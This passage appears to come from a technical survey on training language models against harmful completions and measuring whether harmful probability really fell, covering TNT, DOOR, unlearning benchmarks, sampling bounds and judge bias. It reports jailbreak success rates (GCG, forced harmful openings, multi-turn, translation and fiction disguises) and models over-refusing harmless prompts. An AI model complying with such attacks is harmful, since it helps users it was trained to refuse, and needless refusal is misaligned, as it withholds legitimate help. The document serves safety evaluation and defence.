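Zhang and colleagues tested TNT on a 220-million-parameter T5 model. In one task it summarised news articles, and 21.3% of its summaries contained a name or other entity that the detector could not find in the article. In the other it replied to online comments, and 8.2% of its replies contained toxic words.

One baseline applied gradient ascent to the marked tokens, and the other applied the unlikelihood loss. Both used the ordinary loss on all other tokens, because without it the models soon produced only disfluent text. The table compares settings that reduced toxic replies by at least 75%. BLEU measures word overlap with the original model's replies on a scale from 0 to 100.

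| Method | Toxic replies | BLEU | Unchanged replies | Stray question marks | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 100% | 4 | 16 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 13.6 | 2.1% | 136 | 287 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 20.4% | 1,122 | 23 |
| TNT on marked tokens only | 1.9% | 39.2 | 22.9% | 1 | 23 |
| TNT on all tokens | 1.0% | 60.2 | 39.6% | 3 | 21 |

The last two rows show the effect of each kind of target separately. Replacing unlikelihood with the rescaled target on marked tokens almost eliminated the stray question marks but barely changed the overlap. Most of the overlap came from matching the original distribution on the unmarked tokens, where the baselines used ordinary training. Ordinary training on a model's own most likely replies makes those replies even more likely, whereas matching the distribution also preserves the probability of the alternatives.

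TNT was less successful with the summaries. The only version of TNT to reach a 75% reduction in unsupported names used ordinary training on the unmarked tokens. Its BLEU score was 49.2, compared with 50.3 for unlikelihood, but it produced fewer stray question marks and repeated words (166, compared with 451). With a one-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2, TNT gave the better trade-off up to a reduction of about 50%. Beyond that, the baselines kept more of the original text but introduced many more obvious errors.

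The toxicity figures are probably optimistic, because the same detector marked the training tokens and scored the results. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic text it detects with the share of the text it flags that is actually toxic, was only 65.8 out of 100 on test data.

All these outputs came from greedy decoding, which hides a weakness that matters more for safety. If the original model gives an insult a probability of 0.1% at a position where its greedy reply has a harmless word, the detector marks nothing there. The training target then keeps the insult at 0.1%, and training would raise the probability back to that level if it fell. TNT therefore preserves the probability of unlikely tokens, including harmful ones, except where a harmful token appears in the sampled outputs.

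Unmarked harmful tokens can also gain probability at marked positions. Zhang and colleagues warn that bad words the detector misses may become more common. In one of their examples, a commenter's original reply included a denial of being a "troll". One version of TNT changed the word to "joker", and another to "oldgit", part of the other commenter's username. Developers can mark more tokens and repeat the training. The order doesn't matter because removing token A and then token B leads to the same target as removing both together.

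Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, object that when training removes a word, proportional redistribution passes much of its probability to a synonym. They attribute proportional redistribution to gradient ascent, which in fact gives the leading alternative more than a proportional share, but their objection applies to the rescaled target. In the earlier example after a harmful opening, removing only harmful completion A leaves harmful completion B at 73.7%, while removing both raises the refusal to 80%.

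Their method instead pushes the logits of the model's most probable tokens towards the same value, so that no synonym stands out. In a test of making Llama-2-7B forget 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors, it beat NPO on both forgetting and general ability. It worked better when applied to only the first three tokens of each sensitive passage than to all of them. For harmful requests, however, the most probable tokens usually include the start of a refusal. Suppose a model has four possible answers, two of them harmful, and it refuses 90% of the time and answers harmfully 9% of the time. Making all four answers equally likely would raise the harmful probability to 50%.

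### DOOR and the return to refusal

Rescaling also works poorly when the original model has little safe text left to rescale, as it may after a harmful opening. In that case, the most probable alternative to a penalised token can be another harmful one, and a penalty alone can make harmful text more likely. Zhao, Cai and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with training that makes the model return to a refusal after it has begun to answer harmfully. The loss of their method, DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal), is

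L = −log π(refusal | prompt and the first k tokens of a harmful answer) + NPO loss on the harmful answer.

The number k is random, so the model learns to stop at different points. The model also trains on ordinary instructions, which get 80% of the total weight.

In the earlier four-token example, one step against A alone after the harmful opening, with η = 1, raises the total harmful probability from 75% to 82.8%, as before. One step of refusal training alone lowers it to 44.5%. Doing both lowers it only to 54.8%, because the step against A also moves probability to B.

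The negative part becomes more useful as training proceeds. Under the combined loss, B's logit changes by −η·(1 − W)·p_B, where W is NPO's weight. W starts at 1, so B's logit does not move at first. As A becomes less probable, W shrinks and the refusal training lowers B's logit too. The negative part also helps directly once the refusal is the most probable token. After the refusal-training step that reduced harmful probability to 44.5%, a step against A reduces it to 40.4%.

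Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions. The original models wrote the refusals. To get the harmful answers, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model on 110 harmful examples until it complied with such requests.

The table shows the share of harmful answers in three tests, with Llama first and Gemma second. The last column shows how often the models refused prompts that the paper describes as safe. The conversations lead up to a harmful request over several turns. W-DOOR is a variant that gives more weight to some words of the refusal.

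| Training | Forced harmful opening | GCG attack | Conversation | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% / 34.6% | 30.7% / 19.0% | 52.1% / 55.4% | 40.9% / 42.2% |
| DPO | 21.0% / 6.0% | 13.3% / 14.8% | 52.1% / 44.6% | 45.6% / 43.8% |
| Refusal part only | 7.1% / 1.0% | 14.3% / 15.6% | 51.1% / 50.5% | 39.6% / 40.0% |
| DOOR | 5.5% / 0.9% | 9.3% / 10.6% | 48.9% / 52.5% | 40.7% / 40.7% |
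| W-DOOR | 3.4% / 0.5% | 9.3% / 10.3% | 44.7% / 34.7% | 44.0% / 44.0% |

After forced openings, the refusal part accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding NPO reduced harmful answers only from 7.1% to 5.5% for Llama and hardly at all for Gemma. It helped more against the GCG attacks, cutting their success by about a third. However, the attack strings came from a search against the original models, so an attacker who searched against the trained models would probably succeed more often.

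Other ablations suggest that the partly harmful answers matter. Without them in the training data, models generally became more vulnerable as the forced opening got longer. DPO made safe tokens after a harmful opening even less probable than in the original model. When Zhao and colleagues used plain gradient ascent on the harmful answers, the models lost much of their general ability.

W-DOOR finds the important words by comparing the original model with one trained by DPO. A word's weight is its probability in the DPO model divided by its probability in the original, raised to the power 1/5. If DPO made "cannot" a hundred times as likely at some position, that word gets about 2.5 times the normal weight. This variant gave the best results after forced openings, and other ways of calculating the weights worked about equally well.

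None of the methods did well against multi-turn attacks, possibly because the training data contained only single requests. In the Llama test, W-DOOR resisted seven more of the 94 conversations than the original model did.

The refusal rates in the last column are surprisingly high even before training. In the Safe Unlearning experiments, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused only 4% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so these prompts may include some that a model should refuse. The differences between rows are more informative. Models trained with W-DOOR refused more often than those trained with DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the partial answers contained nothing harmful yet, which would have taught the models to refuse after harmless text. The refusal rate fell again with longer training.

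### Comparing the anchor terms

DOOR and TNT use different anchor terms, and other methods add a KL penalty or further training on ordinary data. The choice affects where the removed probability goes and what else the model loses.

| Anchor term | Where the probability goes on harmful prompts | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on ordinary data | Not controlled | Damage to abilities the data do not cover, and less variety |
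| KL to the reference model on ordinary prompts | Not controlled | Damage on prompts the data do not cover |
| Refusal target | To refusals | More refusals of harmless requests, and less variety |
| Rescaled distribution | To all unmarked completions, in proportion | Little loss of fluency or variety, but unmarked harmful text survives |

The first two terms apply to ordinary prompts, so they affect responses to harmful prompts only through shared weights. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) points out that neither can fully prevent damage, because no dataset covers everything the original model knows.

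The KL term usually protects the model better than the likelihood loss. If the model originally gives three good answers to an ordinary question with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the data contain only the first, the likelihood loss is lowest when the model always gives that answer, whereas the KL term is lowest when all three stay at their original probabilities. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two terms alongside NPO and recommends KL because it preserved ordinary abilities better.

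The direction of the divergence also matters. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) uses the divergence from the original model to the new one, which it calls the standard choice. This direction preserves variety because it penalises the loss of common answers.

A KL penalty on the harmful prompts would control the probability there, but it would also pull the model back towards its old harmful answers. The rescaled distribution avoids this because the marked tokens are removed before the divergence is computed.

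A refusal target controls the destination most directly, but the refusals can spread to ordinary questions. *TOFU* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, trains models to answer "I do not know" in any of about a hundred phrasings, which at least varies the wording. *SEPS* (2025) describes an additional loss for ordinary questions that favours the original answer a over a refusal a′:

L = −(1/β) log σ(β log p(a | q) − β log p(a′ | q)), where q is the question.

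This directly discourages unnecessary refusals. But like the DPO loss, it does not stop both answers from losing probability to a third.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) presents an unlearning method that trains the model to refuse after randomly chosen parts of an unwanted answer, as DOOR does, and to match the original model's distribution on everything it should retain.

This division of labour also makes sense for safety training. If 99% of a model's continuations are harmful, rescaling makes each of the rest, including any nonsense, a hundred times as likely, so a refusal is the better target. If only 1% are harmful, rescaling raises each of the others by about 1% of its old probability, while a refusal target would replace mostly good answers.

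## Measuring whether harmful probability fell

The choice between a refusal target and rescaling depends on how much of a model's output is harmful, and judging the training depends on how much that share fell. Testing one answer per prompt is not enough for either. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained models and compared the greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

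| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, greedy decoding produced a harmful answer to only one request, while sampling produced harmful answers to more than fifty. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more of them beyond about 1,000 samples per request. Someone comparing two training methods with too few samples could likewise pick the worse one.

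The last column shows the share of requests with at least one answer flagged as harmful in 10,000, which can be much higher than the harmful probability. A request with a harmful probability of only 0.01% has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000. Judge errors add up in the same way. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. Olmo's result suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, because even if all of Olmo's flagged answers were mistakes, the error rate would be about one in 50,000. The same rate would account for about 18% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 74% observed, though the judge may make more mistakes with one model's style than with another's.

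Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts, first with three answers each at temperature 0 and then with 20 to 100 answers each at several temperatures. Models with similar scores in the small test differed by up to twofold in the large one. Broadwater concludes that small samples systematically underestimate the risk, but that is true only of the chance of seeing any failure at all. At fixed settings, the expected failure rate is the same in three answers as in a hundred, though the smaller sample is noisier. One sampled answer per prompt can therefore estimate the average failure rate over many prompts, but it can't show whether a few prompts fail often or many fail rarely.

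### How many answers a claim needs

Suppose n independent answers to a prompt contain no harmful one. The true harmful probability is then, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

If none of 1,000 sampled answers is harmful, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer is about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% requires about 30,000 answers, none of them harmful. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses the general form of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers samples with some harmful answers. With one harmful answer in 1,000, the bound rises to 0.47%.

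For judges that give a graded score, Scholten and colleagues offer a much looser bound that assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. If 1,000 answers all score zero, it still allows up to 3.9% of answers to score higher. A developer can recover the 0.3% bound by fixing a threshold in advance and recording only whether each answer exceeds it.

If the thousand answers come from a thousand different requests, the bound applies to the average over requests of that kind. The model could still answer three in every thousand of those requests harmfully every time.

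Showing that a probability fell is harder than bounding a single probability. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer to a prompt from 0.1% to 0.01%. Sampling 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 after gives an expected 1 and 0.1 harmful answers, and more than a third of the time even the sample from before training would contain none. With 10,000 answers each, the expected counts are 10 and 1, which is usually enough to show that the probability fell but not by how much.

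Repeating the training matters as well as repeating the sampling. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on the same data with five random seeds. After four passes through the data, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed and the sampled answers. A difference of that size before and after a single training run could therefore be due to chance.

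### Importance sampling

When harm is rare, ordinary sampling spends nearly all its effort on refusals. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a proposal model q that produces harmful text often, and corrects for the difference. The estimate of the harmful probability is

Ĥ = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ | x)/q(yᵢ | x)

Here y₁ to y_k are the answers drawn from q, p is the probability of an answer under the model being tested, and h is 1 if the judge classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. Unlike the weights in RePULSe, these ratios don't have to add up to one.

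The earlier proposal model draws harmful answer A half the time and harmful answer B a tenth of the time. The main model gives these answers with probabilities 0.008% and 0.002%. Dividing by the proposal model's probabilities, each A counts as 0.016% and each B as 0.02%. If ten draws contain five As, one B and four refusals, which count as zero, the average is 0.01%, the correct total.

The saving is smaller for real completions, because the ratio varies widely between long texts. The more strongly a proposal model favours harmful text, the less it resembles the model under test, and the noisier the estimate can become. Angell and colleagues report that they matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

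They checked this against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, excluding requests whose samples contained nothing harmful. The check therefore supports estimates down to about one in 10,000, but it provides little evidence about much smaller ones, such as the earlier figure of one in eight million for Llama-3.1-8B.

The formula is correct on average for any proposal model that can produce everything the main model can. But a single test can be badly wrong, and after negative training it is likely to underestimate the harmful probability. Suppose a model gives harmful answer A with probability 0.1%, and the proposal model draws A 60% of the time. Training then lowers A to 0.001% and moves the rest to C, a different kind of harmful answer that the proposal model draws once in 10,000 times. The total probability of a harmful answer is still 0.1%. But in nine tests out of ten, 1,000 draws contain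 no C, and the estimate is 0.001%, which looks like a hundredfold improvement. In the tenth test, a single C raises the estimate to about 1%, ten times the true value.

This is an inference from the formula, because Angell and colleagues did not compare models before and after negative training. But one of their results shows how an estimate could miss harmful probability. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful completion from Qwen2.5-7B was 0.0, although a softmax never gives a completion a probability of exactly zero. For one rewording of the question, the estimate was 14%.

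Fitting a new proposal model after training helps, because the old one reflects the harmful completions the main model produced before training. Angell and colleagues also mix some of the main model's own probabilities into the proposal at every token. The proposal can then produce anything the main model can, but a hundred-token completion may still be too rare to appear in its samples. Ordinary sampling from the trained model on some of the prompts is slower, but it doesn't depend on guessing which harmful completions the model now produces.

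### Certified bounds

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid sampling error, but only for the lower bound. They treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token. Their algorithm searches the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. A poor search makes the bound less useful, but the sum still cannot exceed the true total because it only leaves out harmful answers that the search missed.

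In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed chemicals. Ordinary sampling and the search were each limited to 1,000 generated tokens, choosing among the ten most probable at each step.

| Temperature | Harmful answers in ordinary sampling | Statistical upper bound | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
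| 0.2 | 0 | 3.8% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.6 | 0 | 4.7% | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.0 | 0 | 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The search proves that harmful answers remain possible where sampling found none. But the upper bound is the standard Clopper–Pearson bound, which holds with only 95% confidence, and the budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only about 70 answers. The true probability at temperature 1 could be anywhere between one in two million and one in twenty.

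Training has provably reduced the probability of a harmful answer only if the upper bound after training is below the lower bound before it. If the lower bound was 4 × 10⁻⁷, showing this would take about seven million sampled answers, none of them harmful. The method is more practical for prompts where the search finds plenty of harm before training. If the lower bound was 0.1%, then 30,000 sampled answers with no harmful ones after training show at least a tenfold fall, with 95% confidence.

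The bound also assumes that an answer stays harmful once any part of it is harmful. This assumption fits a word list better than a judge that reads the whole answer. Most of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments use word lists, and a listed word counts as harmful even when it appears in a warning.

### How the judge changes the result

All these numbers depend on what the judge counts as harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers from Llama 2-7B for each of 50 harmful requests, at temperature 0.8 and without rewording the requests. They then counted the requests with at least one answer judged successful. Keyword matching, which accepts any answer without a listed refusal phrase, gave 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, a larger language model with detailed scoring instructions gave 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about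 42%. With a single answer per request, all three automatic judges gave 0%.

Some of the answers that passed the keyword test were incoherent text with a few words from the request. Negative training can also produce incoherent text. A keyword judge would count even whitespace or a repeated character as compliance, so a model that produced only nonsense after training would appear more harmful than before. A judge that checks for useful help would count the same text as safe.

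One also cannot correct for a judge by assuming that it is always too strict or too lenient. Nguyen and colleagues also tested attacks that disguise requests. For translation into less common languages, the success rate was 96.0% according to keyword matching and 2.7% according to the language model judge. They read the 50 final answers from one of the three target models and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. For an attack that hides the request inside a fictional story, the success rate was zero according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model judge.

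Even a constant error rate distorts a comparison. Suppose the true harmful probability falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the judge flags every harmful answer but also 0.1% of the harmless ones. The measured rate then falls from 0.2% to 0.11%, so a tenfold improvement looks less than twofold. Missed harm can instead exaggerate the improvement, because if training moves probability to a kind of harm the judge doesn't detect, the measured rate falls even though the true rate doesn't.

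When harm is rare, false alarms are easier to find than missed harm, because people can read every flagged answer. Finding missed harm means reading through the thousands of answers that the judge passed. A second judge trained on different data can narrow the search to the answers on which the two judges disagree.

### Separating a fall from a shift

Measuring whether training reduced harmful probability, rather than moving it to other harmful completions, requires estimating the total probability of harmful completions before and after training with the same judge and decoding settings. The test also has to include requests beyond those used in training.

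| Prompts | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with trained negatives | Total harmful probability, and the share that resembles the negatives | The negatives disappear but the total barely falls |
| Rewordings of those requests | Total harmful probability | Harm falls only for the original wording |
| Kinds of harm absent from training | Total harmful probability | No change, or a rise |
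| Harmful requests with a supplied harmful opening | Share of harmful continuations | The model refuses at the start but continues as before |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refusal rate | More refusals |
| Ordinary requests | Fluency, variety and correctness | Repetition, nonsense or lost abilities |

The first row contains the central comparison. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 answers sampled before training resemble the negatives and 30 are harmful in other ways, and that after training the counts are 2 and 70. Answers resembling the negatives have fallen by 97%, but the total number of harmful answers has fallen only from 90 to 72, because a rise of 40 in other harmful answers offset about two thirds of the reduction. The drop of 18 in the total could also be due to chance, so this test could not show that the model had become safer.

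Scoring known negatives takes little compute, because one pass through the model gives the exact probability of a given text. That may be why so many experiments score nothing else. The hit rates of He and Glass, for instance, cover only listed sentences. Such results cover only the part of the comparison where probability is likely to fall most.

Each rewording of a request needs many samples of its own, because the harmful probability can vary so much between rewordings. Angell and colleagues also used estimates for rewordings to predict the highest harmful probability in a new set of requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a harmful probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If 99.9% of requests have a harmful probability of at most 1%, a set of 1,000 new requests has a 63% chance of including at least one above 1%.

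The predictions were accurate on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests. But Angell and colleagues split the rewordings at random, with 30% for estimation and 70% for testing, so most requests would have had rewordings in both groups. The test shows that the method extends to new wordings, but provides less evidence about new kinds of harm.

A before-and-after test also needs more than one temperature, because the proportional reduction in odds shrinks as temperature rises. Temperature T raises the odds of one token relative to another to the power 1/T. The table shows the effect for a harmful opening whose odds relative to a refusal fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 at temperature 1.

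| Temperature | Odds before training | Odds after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 100-fold |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.0022 | 4.6-fold |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 3.2-fold |

At temperature 1.5, the trained model is more likely to produce the harmful opening than the untrained model was at temperature 1. Temperature can have a much smaller effect when results are averaged over many prompts. In Broadwater's calibration test, one model's failure rate rose only from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. Prompts that fail at every temperature can dominate such an average and hide the ones that fail only occasionally.

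Finally, the comparison needs a control model that gets the same training without the negative term. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions made their models fulfil more unsafe requests. The increase was much smaller when they trained a model on its own answers to the same instructions, so most of it came from the new text. An anchor term that uses outside text could do similar damage and hide part of the benefit of the negatives. Without a control, an improvement from added refusals could also be mistaken for an effect of the negatives, which is why the refusal-only comparison in the Safe Unlearning experiments is useful.

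### The closest existing tests

No published study appears to have run this whole test on a model trained against harmful completions. RePULSe's evaluation estimates the total probability of harmful completions on new prompts, but from only four or five samples per prompt. The Safe Unlearning experiments cover unseen questions, forced openings and unnecessary refusals, but they do not estimate small probabilities by repeated sampling.

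The closest large sampling test concerns forgotten facts. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) generated 200 answers per question from Llama-3.2-1B models trained to forget some of TOFU's fictitious authors. The table shows how often at least one of k answers contained the correct fact when sampling at temperature 1 without top-p. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the text to be forgotten with ordinary training on the rest. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and LoUK is another unlearning method.

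| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| Never trained on the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

The column for one answer gives the total probability of all answers that reveal the fact, averaged over questions, which corresponds to harmful probability. Gradient difference lowered this total by about a tenth and NPO by more than a quarter, both much smaller drops than results on known text would suggest.

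In the last row, a model that had never been trained on the authors still gave a correct answer within 128 attempts for 62.2% of the questions, which it must have done by guessing. Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning gives only an illusion of forgetting is therefore too strong. A news dataset question about which bus route replaced route 666 shows how easily a guess can be right. The correct answer, 669, turned up in 64 samples from the NPO model, but also in 64 samples from a model that had never been trained on the article. Measured against the model that was never trained on the authors, NPO removed about 70% of the excess in single answers and gradient difference about a quarter.

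LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single answer, but it is more likely to leak at least once in 128 answers. Its leaks must be spread thinly over many questions, while BLUR-NPO's come from fewer questions that leak more often. LoUK would score better on a test with one answer per question, but a user who can ask repeatedly would get it to leak on more questions than BLUR-NPO.

Top-p had more influence than temperature. With top-p at 0.2, sampling more answers hardly increased leaks even at temperature 1, but with top-p at 1 it increased them even at temperature 0.2. A top-p of 0.2 leaves only one possible token wherever the most probable token has a probability of at least 20%, which makes sampling nearly greedy. A before-and-after test with a low top-p would therefore miss most of the tail.

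Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested a remedy, RULE, which resembles the relabelling round of the CRINGE loss. In every pass, it samples answers from the current model and adds any that contain leaks to the negative examples. Combined with gradient difference, it reduced leaks to 0.1% in one answer and 4.1% within 128 answers, while the model's score on the other authors rose slightly, from 0.369 to 0.397. This is good evidence that negatives sampled from the model itself cover text that a fixed list misses. But the leak rate is far below that of a model never trained on the authors, so the model had apparently learned to avoid even lucky guesses, which is suppression rather than forgetting.

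The facts in these tests were harmless, but one experiment involved dangerous knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled from models trained to forget the material behind WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics such as biological weapons. The NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26%, about the same as guessing among four options, at every temperature and no matter how many answers they sampled. Their judge found no leaks in its free-form answers, which were gibberish. When the multiple-choice questions included "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time.
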